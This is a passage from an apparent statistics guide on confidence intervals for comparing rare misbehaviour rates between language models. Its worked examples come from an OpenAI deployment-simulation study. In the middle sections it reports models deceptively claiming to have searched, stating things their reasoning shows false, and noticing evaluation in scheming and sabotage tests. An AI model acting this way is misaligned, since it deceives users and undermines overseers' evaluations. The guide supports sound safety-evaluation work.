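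If new samples are too expensive, the evaluator can widen the intervals to account for the number of behaviours. With ten behaviours, computing each interval at 99.5% instead of 95% ensures that all ten contain their true values at least 95% of the time, provided each interval's actual coverage is at least its stated level. The interval for A and B then runs from 0.59 to 15. Widening the intervals makes a false alarm less likely, but the estimated ratio is still 3, and an estimate picked for being the largest is too high on average.

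Shrinkage changes the estimate itself. In a hierarchical model, the evaluator assumes that the true log ratios of the different behaviours vary around a common centre, and estimates from all the data how widely they vary. Each estimate then moves towards the centre, and the noisiest move furthest. If the variance of the true log ratios is τ², the fraction of its distance from the centre that an estimate keeps is

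τ² ÷ (τ² + variance of that estimate)

Suppose the true ratios are centred on 1 and their logs have a standard deviation, τ, of 0.4. About two thirds of the true ratios then lie between 0.67 and 1.49. An observed ratio of 3 based on 4 and 12 events keeps 32% of its distance from 1 on the log scale, so the estimate shrinks to 1.4. The same ratio based on 100 and 300 events keeps 92% of that distance, and the estimate shrinks only to 2.8.

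Analysts of drug side effects routinely do something similar because they compare observed and expected reports for many drugs and symptoms. *Assessment of pancreatitis associated with tocilizumab use* explains that the ratio of observed to expected reports can mislead when either number is very low, and adjusts both numbers to move the result towards no effect. *No evident association between efavirenz use and suicidality* uses a Bayesian estimate of the ratio and counts a drug as a potential signal only if the lower end of the estimate's interval is at least 2.

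How well shrinkage works depends on its assumptions. *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine* notes that a fully Bayesian analysis avoids the winner's curse only if it starts from the correct distribution of effects. With ten behaviours, an evaluator can estimate τ only roughly. If developers had trained the new model specifically to reduce one behaviour, shrinking all the estimates towards the same centre would also be a mistake.

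These remedies don't help if an evaluator tries several graders and keeps the one that gives the largest ratio. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 language models and various instruction wordings. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant result. Fresh responses wouldn't correct this if the same favourable grader labelled them, so the evaluator has to settle on the grader and its instructions before looking at the comparison.

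### OpenAI's deployment simulation study

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of many rare behaviours across several models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. As in the GPT-5.6 evaluation, they had the new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations with its predecessor. Language model graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about using tools. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates with their forecasts.

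The study used about 1.3 million real conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers report rates per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies by the model).

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median forecast error of 1.5 times, where the error is the larger of the forecast and the observed rate divided by the smaller. If the observed rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, a factor of 21.

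Williams and colleagues chose this measure because they care most about large relative errors in forecasting how common a harm will be. A zero count would make the factor infinite, so they smoothed the counts first, as a later section explains. They consider the measure poorly suited to statistical tests, so for those they used the binomial likelihood, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the number of events that occurred. As Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, the likelihood allows for sampling noise when events are rare.

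Forecast errors can rank differently when measured as factors than when measured by the likelihood lost compared with a perfect forecast. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 4.6, an error of a factor of 3.5. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5 and the observed rate was 63.4, a factor of 1.7. But the harassment error is about three times as large as the extremist content error when measured by lost likelihood, because it involves many more events.

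The likelihood also has a bias, towards common behaviours. The simulation did better than a naive forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. It would have had the better average without the most common misbehaviour, which occurred at a rate of 322 per 100,000. In that category, the model presents as true something that its own reasoning indicates is false.

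### Which changes noise could explain

Extremism is the rarest of the nine categories of disallowed content for which the study lists the change from each model to the next, and it has the largest ratio each time. Its rate rose by a factor of 17.9 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, fell by a factor of 2.5 to GPT-5.2 and rose by a factor of 5.6 to GPT-5.4. Small counts are likely to produce swings like these, but real changes could also have contributed.

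The study reports rates instead of event counts. If each conversation supplied one reply, multiplying the rates by the sample sizes gives approximate counts. The table shows these counts for four categories in the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

| Category | Rate per 100,000 | Approximate events | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval | Change per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0 or 1, then 4 | 17.9 | includes 1 | +1.9 |
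| Hate | 11.4 to 38.0 | 23, then 76 | 3.3 | 2.1 to 5.3 | +26.6 |
| Harassment | 32.0 to 70.4 | 64, then 141 | 2.2 | 1.6 to 3.0 | +38.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 to 5.5 | 11, then 11 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.3 | −0.1 |

The extremism ratio is eight times the harassment ratio, but harassment rose by 20 times as many events per 100,000 replies. Noise could explain the rise in extremism but can't plausibly explain the rises in hate and harassment. If the two models had the same true rate, each event would be equally likely to come from either sample. Five events would then split 4 to 1 or more unevenly 38% of the time, and four events would all come from the same sample 12.5% of the time.

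GPT-5's extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 replies can't be a simple count from a sample of 200,000, because a single event in that sample would give a rate of 0.5. If it came from one event in a much larger sample, say a million replies, noise would be a poor explanation for the rise. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and GPT-5's rate is below that limit.

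The fall in extremism from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is a change from about 4 events to 2, which chance could easily produce. The rise to GPT-5.4 has better support, with about 2 events in 200,000 replies followed by about 32 in 700,000. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this unusual would occur about 2% of the time. But extremism was singled out here because it had the largest ratio of nine categories, and if none of the nine had changed, at least one would still show a result that unusual nearly one time in five. An evaluator who had asked about extremism in advance could be fairly confident that it rose, but one who noticed it in the list should want new data.

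The noise in the extremism category also affects one of the study's main comparisons. Williams and colleagues tested whether their simulation predicted the direction of change better than a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 and the difficult prompts for 7. Three of the 13 were in extremism. The simulation predicted all three correctly, while the difficult prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, which counted as a wrong prediction each time. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10, so the simulation's lead shrinks from five correct predictions to two.

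A change too large to be sampling noise may still have causes other than the new model. Across categories, the median variation between weeks under the same model was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though among the largest changes, those between models were larger. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions and other settings during these periods. Some of the weekly variation in the rarest categories must be sampling noise, since GPT-5.1's 200,000 conversations covered four weeks and contained about one extremist reply per week.

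### A precise ratio on a low baseline

The same study contains a ratio that is precise even though it is very large and its baseline is very low. The study measured how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning stated that the model was being evaluated. This happened in 0.018% of 299,000 samples from real use and in 26.8% of about 10,000 samples from tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). The second rate is roughly 1,489 times the first.

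A baseline of 0.018% is less than a tenth of model A's, but in a sample this large it amounts to about 54 events, and the tests produced about 2,680. The variance formula gives

1/54 − 1/299,000 + 1/2,680 − 1/10,000 = 0.0188

and the approximate 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.3 either way, from roughly 1,140 to 1,950, if the samples are independent. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 54 events in real use.

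That precision applies only to this mix of tests. About 6,000 of the 10,000 samples came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and 43.7% of those samples mentioned being evaluated. In the other 14 tests, about 71 of 4,029 samples did, or 1.8%, about 100 times the rate in real use.

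## Computing a confidence interval for two independent samples

For 12 events in 2,000 responses from model B and 4 in 2,000 from model A, three standard methods give three different 95% intervals for the risk ratio. The log interval runs from 0.97 to 9.3, the score interval from 1.02 to 8.8, and the exact conditional interval from 0.91 to 12.8. Only the score interval excludes 1, so the choice of method decides whether an evaluator can call the difference statistically significant. All three assume that the responses are independent and that each model has its own separate sample. (Shared or repeated prompts need other methods, which a later section covers.)

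### The log interval

The log interval, also called the Katz interval, applies the variance formula from the previous section. Its two ends are

risk ratio × e^(±1.96 × SE), where SE = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀)

Here x₁ and n₁ are the numbers of events and responses for model B, and x₀ and n₀ are those for the baseline model. With 12 events for model B and 4 for the baseline, the standard error is 0.576, which gives the interval of 0.97 to 9.3 calculated earlier. The p-value is 0.057, which is the probability of data at least this far from equality if the true rates were equal.

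The calculation is popular largely because it fits in one spreadsheet cell, but it treats the standard error as known, even though the standard error depends on the same few events as the ratio. Model A could easily have produced 2 or 6 events by chance. With 12 events from model B, the standard error would have been 0.76 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

### The score interval

The score interval avoids this by testing each possible ratio, using the noise expected if that ratio were true, and keeping the ratios the test doesn't reject. Koopman published a version for risk ratios in 1984, and Miettinen and Nurminen another in 1985. *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) describes the two as almost identical.

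When events are rare and the samples are equal in size, the test is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose model B's true rate is θ times model A's. Then x₁ − θx₀ should be close to zero. To judge how close, share out the observed total of 16 events in the ratio θ to 1, so that B expects 16θ/(1 + θ) of them and A expects 16/(1 + θ). The variance of a rare-event count is about equal to its expected value, and multiplying a count by θ multiplies its variance by θ². The variance of x₁ − θx₀ is therefore

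16θ/(1 + θ) + θ² × 16/(1 + θ) = 16θ

Dividing the squared gap by its variance gives the test statistic:

(x₁ − θx₀)² ÷ (θ(x₁ + x₀))

The test rejects θ at the 5% level if this exceeds 1.96², or 3.84. For θ = 1 the statistic is 8²/16 = 4, so the test rejects equal rates, though only just (p = 0.046). For θ = 2 it is 0.5, and for θ = 10 it is 4.9. To find the exact ends, set the statistic equal to 3.84, which for these counts simplifies to

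θ² − 9.84θ + 9 = 0

The solutions are 1.02 and 8.82. The full formula, which also works for common events, replaces the counts with rates:

(p̂₁ − θp̂₀)² ÷ (p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/n₁ + θ²p̃₀(1 − p̃₀)/n₀)

The rates marked with a hat are the observed rates, and those marked with a tilde are the most likely true rates if their ratio is exactly θ. Software solves this equation numerically, and for the two models the resulting interval is also 1.02 to 8.8. Miettinen and Nurminen multiply the variance by N/(N − 1), where N is the total number of responses. With 4,000 responses, this makes no visible difference to the interval.

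### The exact conditional interval

The exact conditional interval treats the total of 16 events as fixed and uses a binomial distribution, rather than a bell curve, for how they split between the models. If the samples are equal in size and the true ratio is θ, each event comes from model B with probability θ/(1 + θ), so the number of events from model B is distributed like the number of heads in 16 tosses of a coin with that probability of heads.

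If the rates are equal, the coin is fair. The probability of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is then 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided split the other way gives p = 0.077. For the interval, find the two coins that make the observed split barely plausible. If model B's true share of events were 47.6%, it would produce 12 or more of the 16 only 2.5% of the time. If its share were 92.7%, it would produce 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Converting these shares to ratios gives

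0.476 ÷ 0.524 = 0.91 and 0.927 ÷ 0.073 = 12.8

Unequal sample sizes require dividing both ends of the interval by n₁/n₀. If the 12 events had come from 4,000 responses instead of 2,000, the risk ratio would be 1.5, with an interval of 0.45 to 6.4.

The term "exact" is used loosely here, because conditioning on the total gives an exact interval for the odds ratio but not for the risk ratio, as Fagerland and colleagues note. The binomial split is accurate here only because events are rare enough for each count to follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. For 4 events in 20 responses and 12 in 20, where events are common, the same calculation would give 0.91 to 12.8, which is much too wide.

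Some software defines the p-value differently from the interval. In an example from Fay's *exactci* (2026), one group has 2 events in 17,877 units of observation and the other has 10 in 20,000. R's standard test gives p = 0.042, which suggests a significant difference, but the matching exact interval for the ratio has an upper end of about 1.05, so it includes 1. The test adds up the probabilities of all splits of the 12 events that are no more probable than the observed one, while the interval allows 2.5% in each tail. Doubling the smaller tail instead gives p = 0.061, which agrees with the interval. The two definitions of the p-value coincide when the samples are equal in size, as they are for models A and B.

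### Why the methods disagree about a ratio of 1

Sixteen events can split between two models in only 17 ways, so no cut-off produces false alarms exactly 5% of the time. If an evaluator rejects equality for splits of 13 to 3 or worse, identical models with 16 events trigger a false alarm 2.1% of the time. Including 12 to 4 raises this to 7.7%. The exact method keeps the false alarm rate below 5% for every total, so a 12 to 4 split counts as compatible with equal rates. The score method rejects equality for that split because it is designed to keep the false alarm rate close to 5% on average over all the totals that could have occurred.

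The score interval does well on average. Suppose two identical models are each expected to produce 8 events, so that the total varies around 16. Averaged over all possible counts, weighted by their probability, the score interval wrongly excludes 1 about 4.8% of the time, the log interval 3.6% and the exact conditional interval 2.8%. The exact interval's guarantee holds for every total, but the interval is wider and misses more real differences.

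A common compromise, the mid-p method, counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 12 to 4, it gives p = 0.049 and an interval from just above 1 to 10.8. Its coverage can fall below 95%, but according to Fagerland and colleagues, this seldom happens and the shortfall is usually small.

The three methods disagree about whether the lower end of the interval is above 1, and a single event would change that. If model B had 13 events instead of 12, all three intervals would exclude 1, and if it had 11, all three would include it. The data are moderate evidence that model B has a higher rate, but the true ratio could be close to 1 or as high as about 10. If an evaluator computes all three intervals and reports whichever suits the argument, the stated error rate no longer holds, so the plan should specify the method before anyone has seen the counts.

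### The Bayesian interval

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the test. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. For yes-or-no outcomes, the prior is usually a Beta distribution, because the update is then simple addition. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, the posterior after x events in n responses is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x).

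Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give a few lines of Python that use this to compare two language models. Their code covers the difference and the odds ratio, but a risk ratio needs only one changed line. The steps are:

1. Draw many random rates for model B from Beta(13, 1,989).
2. Draw the same number for model A from Beta(5, 1,997).
3. Divide each rate for B by the matching rate for A.
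4. Sort the ratios and read off the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of them fall.

The interval runs from just over 1 to 8.7. About 98% of the ratios exceed 1, and that share is the probability that model B has the higher rate. A confidence interval can't provide this probability, but how reliable the probability is depends on the prior.

Bowyer and colleagues take 2,000 draws, which is too few when the interval's lower end is this close to 1. Only 50 draws fall below that end, so it varies by about 3% from run to run and can land on either side of 1. A million draws take little time and cut that variation to about 0.1%.

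A flat prior is not neutral for rare behaviour, because it gives rates below 1% a prior probability of only 1%. It effectively adds one event and one non-event to each model's data, which turns 12 and 4 events into 13 and 5 and pulls the ratio towards 1. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), adds only half an event and half a non-event, and gives an interval from 1.04 to 10.0. Krishnamoorthy, Lee and Zhang (2014), in *Closed-form fiducial confidence intervals for some functions of independent binomial parameters*, derive the same distributions by a different argument and give a formula that replaces the random draws.

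The choice matters most when there are very few events:

| Events in A and B | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.40 to 18 | 0.40 to 34 |
| 4 and 12 | 1.01 to 8.7 | 1.04 to 10.0 |
| 40 and 120 | 2.1 to 4.3 | 2.1 to 4.3 |

Changing the prior by half an event nearly doubles the upper end of the interval when the counts are 1 and 3, but makes no visible difference when they are 40 and 120. An evaluator who has tested many similar models could use their rates to build a more informative prior, which would narrow the interval. Bowyer and colleagues warn that the choice of such a prior can be arbitrary and bias the result.

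### Two intervals that fail at low counts

The symmetric interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors on the ordinary scale, can include impossible ratios, and it can also lead to a different conclusion if the evaluator swaps the models. DescTools' *Confidence Intervals for the Ratio of Binomial Proportions*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, lists it under the name Noether. B's rate divided by A's is 3, with an interval from −0.39 to 6.4, while A's rate divided by B's is 0.33, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.71. Only the first interval includes 1, so whether the data appear compatible with equal rates depends on which model is in the denominator. The log, score and exact intervals don't have this problem, because swapping the models inverts both ends.

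Bootstrapping, which suits many complicated statistics because it needs no formula for the noise, fails here for a different reason. The evaluator draws 2,000 responses at random with replacement from model A's 2,000, does the same for model B, and computes the ratio. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Every repetition uses 0.2% as model A's true rate and can only reuse the 4 events that happened to occur.

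In the example, 1.8% of the repetitions contain no events for model A, so their ratios are infinite. These make up most of the top 2.5% of the ratios, and the upper end of the interval is 17. The lower end is exactly 1 because the resampled counts are small whole numbers and often tie. If A had 3 events instead of 4, about 5% of the repetitions would contain no events for A, and the upper end would be infinite. Running more repetitions doesn't help, since the problem is the number of events in the original data.

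Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions for each bootstrap interval and still found coverage well below the stated level in small samples. Some of their bootstrap intervals for odds ratios were about 10¹⁴ wide. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested several kinds of bootstrap on simulated and real evaluation data. Nearly all were overconfident, and Arawjo advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. Even 2,000 responses can be a small sample when the behaviour is rare.

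### Tests of coverage

Fagerland and colleagues calculated each method's coverage exactly instead of estimating it by simulation. For a given pair of true rates and sample sizes, they listed every possible pair of counts, computed each method's interval for each pair, and added up the probabilities of the pairs whose interval contained the true ratio. Their published curves for approximate risk ratio intervals use a true ratio of 2 and samples of 10 or 40 per group.

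The log interval usually covered the true ratio more than 95% of the time, so it was wider than necessary. Adding half an event to each group, a popular adjustment, narrowed it but sometimes lowered its coverage well below 95%. Koopman's score interval almost always had the coverage closest to 95%, and the paper recommends it for both small and large samples. Its coverage can fall below 95% when the sample sizes are unequal and the rates are low. The paper advises against the log interval unless each sample has at least 75 members.

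That threshold is unreliable for rare behaviour. It comes from calculations over a wide range of rates, and at model A's rate of 0.2%, a sample of 75 would contain 0.15 events on average. The samples for models A and B are each more than 25 times the threshold, yet only one of the log and score intervals for their risk ratio includes 1.

The methods can give quite different intervals when there are even fewer events. In one of the paper's examples, a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest, 7 of 34 given the standard dose survived for 24 hours, compared with 1 of 34 given a high dose. The ratio is 7, with a log interval of 0.91 to 54 and a score interval of 1.21 to 43.

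The paper also gives two exact intervals for this trial, 1.15 to 89 and 1.22 to 181. Both are unconditional, meaning they don't fix the total number of events. For each candidate ratio, the calculation uses whichever possible baseline rate is most favourable to that ratio. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, even for common events. Agresti and Min (2001) note that legal and regulatory work sometimes requires such a guarantee. Where it does, Fagerland and colleagues recommend Agresti and Min's version, which gave the narrower of the two intervals.

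Price and Bonett had earlier found that the log interval contains the true ratio far too rarely, the opposite of what Fagerland and colleagues found. Both results can be right, because the log interval is undefined when one count is zero and studies can handle such cases in different ways. Fagerland and colleagues counted the interval in such cases as running from zero to infinity, which always contains the true ratio. When they left those cases out instead, they reproduced the low coverage. If a behaviour is so rare that zeros are common, the log interval's measured coverage therefore depends on how a study handles them.

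Wu and Vos (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Two Proportions*, calculated coverage for 600 combinations of true ratio and overall event frequency, with between 5 and 45 events expected in total. For samples of 20 and 30, they found:

| Method | Median coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Score with small-sample corrections | 96.0% | 90.5% |
| Log | 95.8% | 87.2% |
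| Log with half an event added | 94.8% | 74.1% |
| Exact unconditional | 97.7% | 95.2% |

The medians hardly differ, but the log interval with half an event added can miss the true ratio a quarter of the time. The worst cases occurred when the true ratio was far from 1, where even the score interval missed it too often. Wu and Vos suggest that the risk ratio may be a poor measure where evaluators expect extreme ratios, partly because the denominators are small.

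### Correcting the score interval for skew

An interval can have 95% coverage overall and still miss mostly on one side. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues calculated how often intervals miss on each side. With true rates of 15% and 5%, a ratio of 3, and samples of 50 each, the expected counts are 7.5 and 2.5 events. The score interval lay wholly below the true ratio 3.2% of the time and wholly above it 1.0% of the time. The interval based on the Jeffreys prior was more balanced, at 2.8% and 2.6%, although its total of 5.4% slightly exceeded the intended 5%.

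The score interval tends to sit too close to 1, and its upper end is too low when the baseline count is small. This happens because the ordinary score test assumes that x₁ − θx₀ follows a symmetric bell curve. When θ is large, most of the noise in x₁ − θx₀ comes from θx₀, which is skewed because x₀ is a small count. *Basic contrasts (single stratum)*, the guide to another R package, ratesci, calls a skewness correction essential for risk ratios and reports that the imbalance persists even in large samples of equal size.

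In the rare-event form with 16 events, the corrected ends solve

(12 − 4θ) ÷ √(16θ) = ±1.96 + 0.474 × (1 − θ) ÷ √(16θ)

The last term is the correction. It is zero at θ = 1, so the lower limit, which is close to 1, stays at 1.02. The correction is large at the upper end and raises that limit from 8.8 to 10.5. It doesn't affect whether the interval excludes 1 here, but the higher upper limit is the better figure for judging how bad model B might be.

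### Simulated language model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested confidence intervals on simulated language model evaluations. For each experiment they drew 100 true success rates, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. They checked how often each method's interval contained the true value at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

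For a single model with 100 questions, the textbook interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and it did worse with fewer questions. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, this interval has zero width, even though the true rate is still uncertain. The Wilson score interval and the Bayesian interval with a flat prior both had coverage close to the stated level.

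They also compared two models that had answered separate sets of questions. In small samples, the textbook interval for the difference again had coverage far below the nominal level. For the odds ratio, they tested the exact conditional interval from Fisher's exact test. Its coverage never fell below the nominal level, but it was too wide to be of much use. It was infinitely wide in 43.5% of cases with 3 questions, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100. The Bayesian intervals had excellent coverage for both measures at every sample size.

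Part of that success follows from the design. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, which matches the flat prior, and a Bayesian interval always has the right average coverage when the true rates are drawn from its prior. The extra experiments, in which they drew the true rates from other distributions, are more informative. There the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide with little data, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. In most settings, these intervals still did at least as well as the textbook interval.

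Few of these simulations resemble a test for rare misbehaviour. When rates are drawn evenly between 0 and 100%, only about one in 100 will be below 1%. One extra experiment fixed the success rate at 95%, but the corresponding 5% failure rate is still 25 times model A's. The paper gives good reason to distrust the textbook and bootstrap intervals. It provides less evidence on whether a flat prior is safe at 0.2%, and its simulations didn't include risk ratios.

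### Overlapping error bars

Many evaluation charts show a separate interval for each model. These intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference between the models, so readers are mistaken when they take overlap to mean that there is no real difference. Suppose model A has 10 events in 2,000 responses and model B has 25 in 2,000. The exact 95% intervals for the two rates overlap, at 0.24% to 0.92% and 0.81% to 1.84%, but the exact conditional test gives p = 0.017, and the interval for the risk ratio excludes 1.

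Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is too strict because it adds their margins of error together. This allows for chance pushing A's rate up and B's rate down by a large amount at the same time. Independent errors rarely do that, which is why their variances add rather than their standard errors. If both rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the rates are 3.92 standard errors apart. A test of the difference at the 5% level needs a gap of only 2.77 standard errors, so waiting for the intervals to separate is equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level.

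Checking whether one model's rate lies inside the other's interval errs in the opposite direction. In the original example, model A's exact interval is 0.05% to 0.51%, and B's observed 0.6% lies outside it, but this comparison ignores the noise in B's rate. Computing one interval for the ratio or the difference fixes both problems. Arawjo also lists reading overlapping error bars by eye as a common practice that doesn't answer the question.

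### Choosing a method

The number of events is a better guide to the choice than the number of responses. This table applies five methods to a ratio of 3 in large samples of equal size:

| Events in A and B | Log | Score | Skewness-corrected score | Bayesian (Jeffreys prior) | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 0.97 to 9.3 | 1.02 to 8.8 | 1.02 to 10.5 | 1.04 to 10.0 | 0.91 to 12.8 |
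| 10 and 30 | 1.47 to 6.1 | 1.49 to 6.0 | 1.50 to 6.4 | 1.51 to 6.3 | 1.43 to 6.9 |
| 100 and 300 | 2.4 to 3.8 | 2.4 to 3.8 | 2.4 to 3.8 | 2.4 to 3.8 | 2.4 to 3.8 |

If both models have at least 30 events, the log interval is good enough, and anyone can check it with a calculator. If the smaller count is between 10 and 30, a score interval is a better default, preferably with the skewness correction. Below 10, the corrected score interval and the Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior are both reasonable and give similar answers. If a false alarm would have serious consequences, for instance because the result will be used to delay a release or accuse a competitor, the exact conditional interval is the safer choice at any count. These cut-offs are rules of thumb. A count of zero in either model needs separate treatment, described in the next section.

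All of these methods are available in free software:

| Method | Software |
|---|---|
| Log | BinomRatioCI in the R package DescTools (the default setting) |
| Score | The same function with the method set to "koopman", or the R packages PropCIs and gsDesign |
| Skewness-corrected score | scasci in the R package ratesci, with the contrast set to "RR" |
| Exact conditional | poisson.test in R, or the R packages rateratio.test and exactci |
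| Bayesian | Random Beta draws in R or in Python's NumPy |

In Python, SciPy's binomtest gives the exact interval for 12 out of 16, and the evaluator can convert its two ends to ratios as above. According to the manual for rateratio.test, Fisher's exact test gives similar results for small counts in large samples, because the odds ratio and the risk ratio are then almost equal, but its p-value and interval can still contradict each other.

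Evaluators can check any program by first entering 12 of 2,000 and 4 of 2,000 and comparing the output with the table. The comparison shows which method the program uses by default and whether it has put the intended model in the denominator.

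## When one model shows no events

Suppose the baseline model, A, shows the behaviour in 0 of 2,000 responses and model B in 8 of 2,000. The observed rates are 0% and 0.4%, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. The log interval is also undefined, because its variance formula includes one divided by the number of events in A.

Finding no events in 2,000 responses can't establish that model A's true rate is exactly zero, so it doesn't justify calling model B "infinitely more likely" to misbehave. If A's true rate were 0.04%, a tenth of B's observed rate, a sample of this size would contain no events 45% of the time. For the same reason, if A is a retrained version of B, the result doesn't show that training "eliminated" the behaviour. At a rate of 0.04%, ten million responses would still contain about 4,000 events.

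### The rule of three

If each response independently contains the event with probability p, the chance that n responses contain none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials. A simpler version follows from taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

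p ≈ 3/n

For model A, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were then claiming complication rates of zero.

The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval has only 2.5% on that side, which raises the 3 to 3.7 and A's limit to 0.18%.

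Evaluators can also use the rule before a test to see how rare a behaviour the test could detect. Sheahan and Carroll generated new replies to about 100,000 public conversations, and note that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

A small sample with no events may show very little. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, or 12 times the old rate. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

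The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was whenever a trial reports no harm. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably find a new type only if it occurred at least ten times, and that there could be up to ten new types. The lowest rate they could rule out was therefore 0.0029%, or 20 expected events, compared with 3 under the rule of three.

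### A lower bound on the ratio

Because A's true rate could be extremely close to zero, the counts put no upper limit on the ratio. They do put a lower limit on it. In the exact conditional calculation, with samples of equal size and a true ratio of θ, all 8 events come from model B with probability (θ/(1 + θ))^8. Setting this to 2.5% gives

θ/(1 + θ) = 0.025^(1/8) = 0.631, so θ = 0.631 ÷ 0.369 = 1.7

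The 95% interval therefore has a lower limit of 1.7 and no upper limit. If the rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur with probability 0.008, so the evidence that B has the higher rate is stronger than it was with 4 and 12 events. A's rate is at most 0.59 times B's, so if A is the retrained version of B, the developers can claim a reduction of at least 41%.

The 1.7 figure has 97.5% confidence as a one-sided bound, and the one-sided 95% bound is 2.2. An evaluator who would have reported a difference in either direction should use 1.7, because choosing 2.2 after seeing which model had no events doubles the risk of error.

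The score interval also has no upper end here. With no baseline events, its test statistic in the rare-event form reduces to 8/θ, which exceeds 3.84 when θ is below 2.1. For other counts in equal samples, the lower limits are:

| Events in B, with none in A | Exact conditional | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

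The score interval excludes equal rates from 4 events upwards, and the exact interval from 6.

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the same 75 prompts produced no unsafe responses in English and between 5 and 8 in each of five other languages, 35 in all. The paper describes the English result as "zero leakage", but by the rule of three, the true English rate could be as high as 4%. By the exact conditional method, the pooled rate in the other languages is at least 1.8 times the English rate. The lower limit is 1.7 for Swahili and Bengali, with 8 events each, and 0.92 for Tagalog, with 5, so Tagalog and English could have the same rate. These limits treat the responses as independent, although the prompts were translations of one another.

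Two shortcuts give the wrong lower bound. Dividing B's observed 0.4% by A's upper bound of 0.15% gives 2.7, which is too high because it ignores the noise in B's rate. Dividing the lower end of B's exact interval (0.17%) by the upper end of A's (0.18%) gives 0.94, which is too low because it assumes that chance distorted both rates a lot, in opposite directions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds pessimism in this way.

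Using an upper bound in a denominator is not cautious, because it lowers the result. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a probability of about 2% that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead used their best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, and got about 5%.

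A zero does not cause this problem for the risk difference. Newcombe's method, one of several in the *Two Proportions* chapter of the NCSS statistical software manual, gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.79 percentage points for 0 and 8 events.

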